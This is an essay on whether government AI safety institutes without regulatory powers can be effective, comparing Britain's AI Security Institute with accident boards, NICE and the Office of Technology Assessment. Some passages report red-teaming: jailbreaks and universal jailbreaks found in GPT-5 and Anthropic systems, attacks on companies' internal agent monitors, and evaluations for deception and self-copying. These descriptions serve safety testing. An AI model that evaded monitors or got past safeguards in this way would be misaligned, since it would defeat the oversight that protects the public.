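# Can AI safety institutes outside established regulatory structures be effective?

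## What is an AI safety institute, and in what sense does it stand outside regulation?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan set one up in February 2024, and several other governments have since founded similar bodies or given the role to an existing organisation. Their core staff are researchers and engineers. The institutes can ask a company for early access to a model and report their findings to the company and their own government, but in most countries they cannot require either to act on the findings.

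Officials are most concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, whereas a narrow program does a single job, such as reading X-rays. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) quotes the British definition, which covers any highly capable general-purpose model that can match or exceed the advanced models of the day. A model that meets this definition one year may therefore no longer meet it the next.

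### Where the institutes came from

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 took governments by surprise. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, called it "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper. The government had announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. In November, as it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, which has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025.

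Ministers argued for a public body mainly because companies were testing their own models, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests, such as those on weapons, also draw on secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers did not want to write rules for a technology they did not yet understand, so they wanted the institute to build that understanding first. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

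The summit also changed what companies would promise. Until then, Mohanty and Bharadwaj write, companies normally briefed officials on the risks of their models. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU followed with institutes of their own, a pattern that became known as the "Bletchley effect". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link such institutes in an international network.

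### What the institutes do

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the bodies of seven jurisdictions and grouped the British, American and Japanese ones as a "first wave". All three were government bodies with technical expertise at their core, and they dealt with the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy as a whole. None could regulate. Araujo and colleagues divide the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with testing central to each.

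Testing, which people in the field call evaluation, starts from a harm. Suppose the worry is that a model could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. The evaluators turn the worry into tasks with checkable results, run the model on them many times, try to get round its safeguards, and compare its performance with what people manage without it. For the British institute's early tests the UK government named four areas:

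- abilities that would help an attacker, for example in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry;
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias;
- the strength of a model's safeguards;
- abilities that could lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The UK government wrote that its AI Safety Institute would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airline can fly its new plane, but a developer (a company that trains frontier models) may release a model even if the institute has just reported something alarming about it.

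The rest of the work varies more from country to country. The American institute drafted guidance on how developers should manage the risk of misuse, and the British one released its testing software, Inspect, for free. Japan's government announced that its institute would adopt methods from partners abroad and do no research and development itself. Britain also wanted its institute to pass information between firms, since competition law and trade secrets limit what rival companies can tell one another. The British institute housed the secretariat of an international scientific report on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Araujo and colleagues were writing in October 2024, when only the British institute had published substantial evaluations, so their account of the American and Japanese institutes partly describes plans.

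Araujo and colleagues also suggest why the first wave of institutes had no powers. They argue that staying clear of regulation kept the institutes small and quick, and let them avoid political fights and recruit well-known researchers. Being part of government still gave the institutes some leverage, because a company that refuses a voluntary test makes compulsory testing more likely. This leverage is an inference rather than a finding, and it lasts only while companies believe that compulsion is a real prospect. Araujo and colleagues also record complaints that the institutes duplicate the work of standards organisations and are too close to the industry they examine.

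### Three meanings of "outside"

Whether an AI safety institute stands outside the regulatory structure depends on whether "outside" refers to its location, its legal standing or how others must use its work.

An institute is outside in location when it is not part of a ministry. The British AI Security Institute is inside, since it describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Consistent with this, it does not appear among the agencies and other public bodies listed in the department's statement of who answers to Parliament for its money (DSIT, 2026). The American centre is also inside, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Singapore's institute is outside, because the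 government gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

A body is outside in law when no statute lays down its existence, duties or powers, so a minister alone can remove them. The British institute and the American centre are both outside in this sense. British ministers founded theirs with a policy paper. They also promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided it kept demonstrating a need for the money. Such arrangements are easy to change. In its statement, DSIT distinguishes bodies created by Parliament, often with guarantees of independence, from bodies that are separate only administratively. In August 2025 the government announced that it would fold the UK Space Agency, an executive agency, into DSIT, and it had done so by April 2026.

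A public body can be further from ministers than another and still have more legal power. The same DSIT statement lists Ofcom, the British communications regulator, as having an independent board, which puts it further from ministers than the AI Security Institute. Ofcom also enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine companies, while the institute has no rules to enforce.

A body is outside in use when no ministry, court or sector regulator (a regulator for one field, such as medicines or aviation) has a duty to consider its findings. This is the least visible of the three because it doesn't appear on an organisation chart. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute would share its findings with regulators and companies "appropriately", and that it was working on ways for companies to respond to them. It did not create a duty to respond, which is a legal obligation to answer advice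 publicly without having to follow it. A year later, *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) still listed coordination with regulatory bodies among the open questions from an expert workshop at Oxford.

Public debate tends to focus on the legal sense, on whether institutes should have powers of their own. But a rule requiring the medicines regulator to read and answer an institute's reports could change what happens to the institute's findings without giving it new power over any company.

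### Eight bodies compared

The EU AI Office is inside the regulatory structure on every count. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank CFG, calls it an outlier because it is the only body in the group with regulatory powers. India had no institute when the network formed, but Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, reported in October that the government was opening public consultations on one.

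| Body | Host | Legal basis | Power over developers | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (AISI) | Directorate of DSIT | Ministerial decision | None | £120m extra announced October 2026; over 100 technical staff |
| United States (CAISI) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce | Departmental decision | None | $10m for 2024–25; about a dozen staff in 2024 |
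| EU (AI Office) | European Commission, digital directorate | Powers from the EU AI Act | Enforces the Act | €46.5m to set up |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision | None | No clear figure in 2024 |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | None | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | None | S$50m set-up grant in 2022 |
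| Canada | Federal innovation ministry | Government decision | None | C$50m over five years from 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, electronics and IT ministry | Government programme | None | – |

The British figures are recent. The £120 million comes from The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report published just before the October 2026 budget, and the staff count comes from DSIT. CFG and Araujo and colleagues compiled the American, European, Singaporean and Canadian sums in 2024, so these indicate the scale on which governments began, not what they spend now. The starting sums differ widely. Britain began with £100 million, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are, began with $10 million, which Congress has to renew each year.

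### How a finding comes to matter

An institute is effective if decisions and outcomes differ because it exists. Five things must all happen for that, and they are the steps to influence against which the rest of the evidence can be set:

1. Access: the institute gets to examine the model.
2. Finding: it discovers something true and important.
3. Delivery: the finding reaches someone with the power to act on it.
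4. Decision: that person acts.
5. Changed outcome: the action makes a difference in the world.

Each step depends on the one before, so small losses compound. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time when the previous one has succeeded, all five succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Improving a step that already works well does little when another is weak. Even with perfect access and perfect tests, an institute can change at most one outcome in ten if its findings reach the right decision-makers only one time in ten.

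This can go wrong when an institute delivers its findings, as in the following hypothetical case. An institute tests a model two weeks before release. With its safeguards removed, the model works out how to change the dose on a common make of infusion pump through a hospital's network. The evaluators repeat the attack and confirm it on a real pump. They send their report to the developer, under an agreement that keeps test results confidential, and to their own ministry. The developer adds a filter that stops the model from answering such requests.

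But the flaw is in the pump, and other models will find it before long. The AI Security Institute estimates that, on cyber tasks, recent models that anyone can download match closed ones from four to seven months earlier. The medical devices regulator could order the manufacturer to repair the pump, but it is not a party to the access agreement and has no right to see the report, and nobody at the ministry has the job of passing it on. The regulator might well have acted within days, but it never learns of the flaw, and hospitals go on using the pump. A rule about who must receive which findings would have helped here, but a bigger testing budget would not.

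The episode would look like a success in the institute's annual report, with one more model tested, one more vulnerability found and one more developer that cooperated. Real reporting has the same weakness. DSIT (2026), in its annual report for 2025 to 2026, credits the British institute with tests of more than 30 advanced models, access agreements with the major developers, a first report on trends in frontier AI and a technical staff of over 100. These facts bear on access and the capacity to find things, and an institute that lacks either can do nothing. But a reader cannot tell from them whether any company delayed a release or any ministry changed a rule. DSIT reports the institute's work under an outcome it calls "technology you can trust", and the one indicator it attaches to that outcome is the share of adults who say they met harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks.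 Tests of frontier models could hardly change that number. Counting tests may also do some harm, because it rewards testing many models quickly over testing one dangerous model slowly.

Even a complete list of decisions would not show what would have happened without the institute. Developers test their own models and might have caught the same flaw a week later. Much of what an institute finds stays confidential, and when its warnings work, there is no incident to observe. Comparing countries helps little, because several governments set up their institutes within months of one another and these institutes deal with the same few companies. The institutes and developers, who are best placed to know, also have an interest in the answer, because an institute needs its budget renewed and a developer gains by showing that an outside examiner made its product safer.

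A British episode from November 2026 illustrates most of these difficulties. The institute sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee on 30 November and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair himself. No law had required him to read the letter. According to 10 Downing Street's official account of the hearing, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had also spoken over the preceding days with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a cyberattack had just knocked out services at the work and pensions ministry. The letter may have been decisive, or he may have been going to set up the committee anyway.

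Dated records can reduce doubt about whether an institute's report changed what a developer or ministry did. The most useful records would show that the developer or ministry did not know of a problem until the institute reported it, then changed course and cited the report as the reason, preferably when keeping quiet would have been more comfortable.

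## How have earlier oversight bodies without enforcement powers fared?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has kept dated records of its recommendations and the replies since 1967. It investigates crashes, writes to whoever could prevent the next one, and puts the replies in a public database, but it cannot order anyone to act on its advice. Congress later created the Chemical Safety Board on the same model, and the White House has repeatedly tried to close it. Because the two boards have very similar powers, comparing them helps show what else affected how they fared.

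### Two boards that investigate accidents

Congress created the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation, then separated the two with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The department contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and writes flight rules, so crash investigators sometimes have to fault the department. Congress wanted the board to be free to reach conclusions "that may be critical" of the regulators, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them*.

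In September 2022 a de Havilland Otter seaplane pitched nose-down and hit the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a lock ring was missing from the mechanism that sets the angle of the tail, which had allowed a nut to unscrew in flight. The board sent recommendations to the American and Canadian regulators and to the manufacturer. De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they take the part apart. The board closed three recommendations as satisfied in April 2026, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page.

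The U.S. Code's *49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to tell the board in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse. The section does not apply to airlines, manufacturers or state governments. A 2002 law, recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code, reinforced the duty by requiring the secretary and the pipeline regulators to "fully comply" with it. British ministers owe the Climate Change Committee a similar reply.

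How often do recipients do what the board asks? The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. A figure that steady is probably a running total since 1967, so it would hide a bad year. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed a single batch instead, the 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025 the board had closed 80 of them as acceptably handled and 29 as unacceptably handled, while 69 remained open. (It had reconsidered the other nine, or dropped them because the recipient no longer existed.)

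That is 43% of the whole batch, or 73% of those that ended in a clear yes or no. The board was satisfied with progress on 55 of the open recommendations. If all 55 are adopted, the share adopted will reach about three-quarters (135 of 178), somewhat below the official rate. That is a high share for a body that cannot compel anyone, but the process is slow. The median closed recommendation took 1,463 days, or four years, to close.

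Individual cases vary widely around that median. In 2018 the board urged a ban on open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not release quickly, and the FAA imposed one three days later. But the board repeated a recommendation on safety management at charter operators seven times before a 2024 FAA rule satisfied it. Two related recommendations, on flight data recorders and on monitoring what they record, were still open in 2025, and the board considered the replies to them unacceptable.

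The NTSB also grades the responses to its recommendations itself, and its *Status Definitions* page says that it does no formal studies of what the recommendations cost or save. Its record is therefore better evidence of whether recommendations were delivered and what recipients decided than of whether outcomes changed. Even a respected board does not always get prompt action after a disaster. In January 2026 the NTSB adopted 50 recommendations on the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter that had killed 67 people over Washington a year earlier. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

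Congress modelled the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) on the NTSB because it thought existing agencies were not investigating major chemical accidents adequately, according to WTOP's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The board opened eight years after its founding law passed, based on the opening date in the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*.

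| | NTSB | Chemical Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Created in 1967, independent under the 1974 act | Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, open since 1998 |
| Annual budget | $145m (2025) | $14m (2026) |
| Staff | 416 (September 2025) | Fewer than 50 |
| Who must reply | Secretary of Transportation, in 90 days | Environmental Protection Agency and Labor Department, in 180 days |
| Recommendations | Over 15,800 | 1,061 |
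| Official result | About 82% accepted | 88% closed, accepted share not given |
| Board seats filled in 2026 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The boards' overall figures on results are not comparable. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counts 932 of its recommendations as closed, but a board can close a recommendation because the recipient refused it.

Both boards can subpoena evidence, neither can fine anyone, and both have a legal right to replies from the main federal regulators in their field. So their legal powers cannot explain why the NTSB's budget rose from $56.8 million in 2000 to $145 million in 2025 while the chemical board has spent much of the last decade under threat of closure. Scope may explain part of it. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, so an airline or manufacturer can expect to deal with it again. The chemical board chooses its cases. Catherine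 Sandoval, a member until July 2025, says about eight reportable incidents happen a month and the board investigates a small share of them, in a Seattle Times report republished by Chemical Processing as *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*.

A company that expects never to deal with the board again has little reason to answer it. Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Ohio exploded in 2021 and killed a worker, has given no substantive reply to five recommendations that the board issued in 2023, even after pleading guilty to federal criminal charges in September 2026, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion* (2026). In aviation, by contrast, the NTSB sends most of its recommendations to the FAA, a regulator it will deal with again. The FAA received 70% of the recommendations in Roggow's batch.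 The NTSB's recommendations on roads, railways, ships and pipelines go to a wider mix of companies, associations and public bodies.

The White House wants to close the chemical board, arguing that it duplicates the work of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told WTOP that those agencies mainly look for broken rules, whereas the board looks for causes, including those no rule covers. For instance, after a toxic leak killed a worker at a DuPont plant in 2010, the board's investigators blamed deferred maintenance and poor communication between operators.

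The White House has tried to close the Chemical Safety Board six times since 2017, and Congress has refused each time, according to Safety+Health. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked only for the board's emergency fund of $844,145, to pay for shutting it down, according to Mondaq's *President's FY 2026 Budget Requests Would Eliminate CSB, Reorganize CPSC*. Congress instead gave the board $14 million. The funding bill passed 82–15 in the Senate and 397–28 in the House, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Those margins are weak evidence of support for the board, because the bill also funded much larger agencies, including the Departments of Commerce and Energy (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026), and hardly anyone would have voted it down over a body this small.

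For the 2027 budget, a House subcommittee proposed cutting the Chemical Safety Board's funding to $8.2 million. On 26 May 2026 a tank failed at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people, and the board opened an investigation within a day. The full committee then approved $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The timing suggests that the disaster helped the board, but doesn't prove it. The board has also had help from the companies it investigates. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, said it was lobbying the White House and Congress to keep the board, whose reports its members use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

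In the autumn of 2026 the board was open, but its full-year funding was unsettled. President Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September that expires on 11 December at the latest, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), the stopgap holds agencies at 2026 levels, with listed exceptions, while the committee's full-year bill would keep the board's funding flat.

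Vacancies can weaken a board without a vote in Congress. Three of the Chemical Safety Board's five seats are vacant. The NTSB has a rule that helps keep it staffed: a member whose term ends may stay until a successor arrives. Under that rule, Thomas Chapman, whose term ended in December 2023, was still listed as a member in April 2026.

### NICE and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also started as an adviser. It opened in 1999 to end a "postcode lottery" in which a patient's address decided whether the local health authority would pay for a drug. NICE judges whether a treatment does enough good for its price, measuring the good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or two years at half of full health. For most of its history, NICE has tended to approve drugs that cost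 less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY they add.

Ministers set up NICE by order, without a dedicated act of Parliament, and health authorities could ignore its early recommendations. The drug industry still took them seriously. When NICE advised against the flu drug Relenza in its first autumn, the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, protested loudly and hinted at moving research abroad.

In January 2002, ministers directed health authorities to fund any treatment that NICE approved in a technology appraisal, normally within three months. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 put NICE on a statutory footing from April 2013, and regulations carried the funding obligation over. Health authorities therefore had to act on NICE's appraisals 11 years before the act's protection of NICE took effect. NICE's clinical guidelines, such as those on treating diabetes, remain advisory.

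NICE's appraisals bind the National Health Service (NHS), which buys the drugs, but not the companies that sell them. The companies still cooperate because a favourable appraisal opens a very large market. NICE has therefore become one of the most important bodies the industry deals with, despite having no power over it.

Trevor Sheldon and colleagues (2004), in *What's the evidence that NICE guidance has been implemented?*, studied prescribing data, patients' notes and interviews from NICE's first years and found that the NHS followed its guidance unevenly. Doctors and managers followed it more readily when the profession already supported it, the evidence was convincing and nobody had to find extra money. A funding rule deals with the money but cannot persuade sceptical surgeons.

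The obligation may not have improved health overall. Huseyin Naci and colleagues (2024), in a *Lancet* analysis of the new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, estimated that the drugs produced about 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion, and that the same money would have produced about 5 million QALYs if spent on existing NHS services. The comparison depends on an estimate, disputed among economists, of what the NHS gives up when it spends at the margin. If it is even roughly right, NICE's threshold was too generous, and ministers made that error more expensive by giving the threshold real force.

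Politicians also became more involved once NICE's advice was binding. While NICE could only advise, few people outside medicine had a reason to fight over its cost threshold. From 2011 the government ran a separate fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, until a 2016 reform put NICE's appraisals back at the centre of funding decisions. In December 2025 ministers agreed to raise the threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States.

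The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had a grander launch but fared worse. The government announced it in the November 2017 budget as an adviser on data and artificial intelligence. In a 2018 consultation, the government said it intended to put the centre on a statutory footing, and in November 2018 it opened the centre within the culture and digital department, with an expert board and an independent chair, Roger Taylor. Ministers promised to respond publicly to the centre's recommendations, but the promise was not legally binding, and they never introduced a bill to give the centre statutory status.

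The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had some influence. In November 2020 it published a review of bias in algorithms that help to decide matters such as who gets a job interview or a loan. The review recommended requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms behind significant decisions about individuals. A year later the government responded with a voluntary disclosure standard, and in February 2024, more than three years after the review, it said that departments would have to use it. Compliance was weak. By January 2025 departments and other public bodies had published only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

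Ministers could wind down the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation without a vote because Parliament had never legislated for it. After the centre moved into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the department let the centre's expert board lapse in September 2023. Two months later DSIT founded the AI Safety Institute, also without an act of Parliament. In February 2024 DSIT renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and it later absorbed the unit into its ordinary teams.

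Like the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, NICE had no act of its own when ministers gave its verdicts legal force in 2002, so a statute does not seem to explain why the two fared differently. NICE gave a yes-or-no answer to a question that ministers had to settle but preferred not to settle themselves, since refusing a drug to a dying patient is politically awful. The Centre produced thoughtful reviews of a broad subject, but no official needed one before making a decision. I suspect that NICE's usefulness led to the legal duty at least as much as the duty made it useful, although two cases cannot establish which came first.

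### An office that lost its only patron

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 because lawmakers had come to depend on the executive branch for technical advice about projects, such as supersonic airliners, that the executive branch wanted them to fund. The office opened in 1974 and served only Congress. It closed in 1995, though the Act is still in force.

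A study by the Office of Technology Assessment began with a request from a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided whether the office should take it on. Staff then recruited an advisory panel that deliberately included rival interests, so a panel on acid rain might include both a coal company and an environmental group. They commissioned outside papers, sent drafts to reviewers, and after a year or two published a report that set out options and their consequences but made no recommendation. By the end, the office had about 200 staff and a budget of some $22 million a year, and had published around 750 reports.

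Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its reports often arrived after the vote they were meant to inform, and that Congress already had other research arms, including the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service. Conservatives also suspected the office of a liberal tilt, above all after the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, judged in a 1984 background paper for the office that the prospect of a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was remote. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it.

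Defenders replied that the office was cheap and that a single good study could pay for years of its work. They often said that its review of a plan to replace the Social Security Administration's computers had saved $368 million. Such savings are hard to verify because they depend on a guess about what Congress would otherwise have spent. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman and former head of the glassmaker Corning, led an attempt to rescue the office from his own party.

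Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 on a promise to shrink government, and they wanted to begin with Congress's own budget. They cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in September 1995. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that the office had survived for two decades by making itself neutral, since it served committees of both parties and could not risk offending either. But because it was neutral, few members needed it badly enough to fight for it, though many found it useful.

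The Chemical Safety Board, which has a similar budget in dollars, has also faced demands for its closure, but Congress protects it from the White House. When Congress turned on the Office of Technology Assessment, no other branch had an interest in stepping in. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) set up a science and technology assessment team that does some of the closed office's work. The team sits inside an agency that is too large and too useful to Congress to be closed lightly.

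### Which agencies last

Five bodies are a small sample, and political scientists have studied far more. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, which seemed to confirm the saying that agencies never die. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) showed that Kaufman's method overstated how long agencies last, because it tracked only organisations that existed in 1923 and so missed every agency that opened and closed in the next 50 years.

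Lewis used the United States Government Manual, the official directory, to list the more than 400 administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 62% had closed. He then used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies reach their tenth year and four of them close during it, the hazard for that year is 4%. The method can also include agencies that were still open in 1997, whose full lifespans were not yet known, and compare the hazards of agencies with different designs.

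Agencies were more likely to be terminated once politicians hostile to their founders took over. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) and a 2004 article on the durability of insulated agencies, Lewis found that agencies lasted longer when their design shielded them from the president. The protections he examined include placement outside the cabinet departments, a governing commission instead of a single head, fixed terms for its members and legal requirements for their qualifications. The NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board have all of these protections, while the British and American AI institutes have none.

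There is a serious objection to reading this as advice. Congress insulates the agencies it cares about and would probably have defended many of them anyway, so part of the apparent effect of design may come from that support. Insulation can also fail. President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before his term ended. Lewis also measured how long agencies lived, not whether anyone listened to them.

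The British case needs separate evidence, because a prime minister with a majority usually controls Parliament and can undo most protections. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, Oliver James and colleagues (2016) ran a similar analysis on British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These agencies resemble the British AI institute more than any American board does, because a ministry runs them at some distance but can close them without an act of Parliament. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and more so when the media were paying attention. Agencies that earned some of their own income were less likely to be closed. Whether an agency met its performance targets made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for an institute that hopes good work will protect it.

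Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is more hopeful. It examines how some US agencies between 1862 and 1928 came to set policy themselves, with politicians deferring to them even when the politicians would have preferred something else. These agencies sat inside ordinary departments, so formal independence does not explain their autonomy. Carpenter argues that three conditions had to hold together. An agency's leaders needed aims that differed from those of the politicians above them, the capacity to do things nobody else could do, and a reputation for that capacity among many different groups, so that a politician who attacked the agency would anger farmers, doctors and newspaper editors at once.

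Carpenter's cases include the Department of Agriculture, whose chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, tested preservatives in food and spent years winning over women's clubs, doctors and some manufacturers before Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The Post Office built similar support through rural mail delivery. Carpenter also studied a failure, the Department of the Interior, which never built a comparable reputation, and this makes his argument stronger than success stories alone would. The weakness is that historians usually recognise a strong reputation by the deference it earned, which makes it hard to use reputation to explain deference.

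The argument fits the accident boards rather well. The NTSB credits its influence to a reputation for objectivity and thoroughness, and the chemical board's defenders include unions, local residents and the chemical industry. The Office of Technology Assessment had the capacity, but its reputation was limited almost entirely to the members of Congress and staff who read its reports, and the 1994 election replaced many of these supporters.

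### How far the comparison reaches

Historians seldom write about advisory units that produced a few reports and closed, so any selection of past bodies favours the memorable ones and overstates what advice can do. Lewis's count corrects for this bias only for survival, and nobody has made an equivalent list of how often advisory bodies changed a decision.

The accident boards also have a legal right to the evidence, which AI institutes mostly lack. An airline cannot decline an NTSB investigation. NICE gets its evidence because drug companies want to sell their products. The influence of these bodies without enforcement powers is therefore weak evidence of how a body that needs the maker's permission to test products would fare. It mainly shows what happens after a body has made a finding.

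The findings also differ. A crash investigator has wreckage, victims and a cause that engineers can usually agree on, and Longview showed how quickly a disaster can change a budget. An institute that tests an AI model before release is warning about something that has not happened. NICE is a closer comparison because it also judges products mostly from trials, but it has the advantage that a drug approved this year will be the same molecule in five years.

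Speed is the hardest difference to overcome. Four years for a typical aviation recommendation is tolerable because aircraft fly for decades and a late fix can still save lives. The British institute estimates that models anyone can download trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, so a recommendation about one model could be out of date long before a regulator on the aviation timetable acted on it. Recommendations about procedure, such as who must receive a test result and by when, would stay useful for longer. The FAA banned the harness flights within three days, which suggests that the delay is not inherent to advisory bodies. In that case the hazard was obvious, the board marked its recommendation urgent, and the agency that received it already had the power to stop the flights.

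## What has the British institute achieved without legal powers?

Unlike the accident boards, the AI Security Institute sees only what developers agree to show it, and nobody is required to respond to its findings. Developers have still let it test more than 30 advanced models, and its testers have found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said publicly that they changed their products as a result. The institute also has the Prime Minister's attention, although by late 2026 ministers had so many reasons to act on AI that it is hard to credit any one cause. There is very little evidence on whether the institute's work has made anyone safer.

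### What developers have shown the institute

By February 2024, the AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their developers released them, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its dated list of publications. By the end of that year, it and its American counterpart had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institute has since gained deeper access to companies' systems. In November 2025 it reported on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which it had tested for signs that the model's aims differed from its developer's. By July 2026 its staff were attacking frontier companies' internal monitors, which customers never see and which the companies use to watch their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools). The institute needs no permission to test models that anyone can download,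 and it and the American centre jointly tested the cyber skills of one of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.

In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety, and it published an evaluation within a week, according to Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

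The institute lost this access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold back new models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access among the gaps in British oversight.

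### What developers did with the findings

Much of the institute's work on safeguards is searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent with training or filters. A universal jailbreak works for almost any forbidden request, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request.

The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. OpenAI's own, more restrained account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), describes more than a dozen reports from the institute's testers on the safeguards of GPT-5 and another product, ChatGPT Agent. Some reports led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how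 OpenAI enforces its policies or to more training for the filters that detect dangerous content. A user who gets past a filter also still needs materials, skill and a laboratory to make a weapon.

Anthropic published its account in the same month. The institute had found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful requests well enough to escape detection. Anthropic wrote that the discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching that vulnerability.

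These accounts are the best evidence that the institute changes what companies do, because each company attributed a change to the institute's reports. But the companies chose what to publish, and neither had much reason to describe findings it had set aside. The institute publishes nothing like the NTSB's database of recommendations and replies, so outsiders can't tell how often developers act on its findings.

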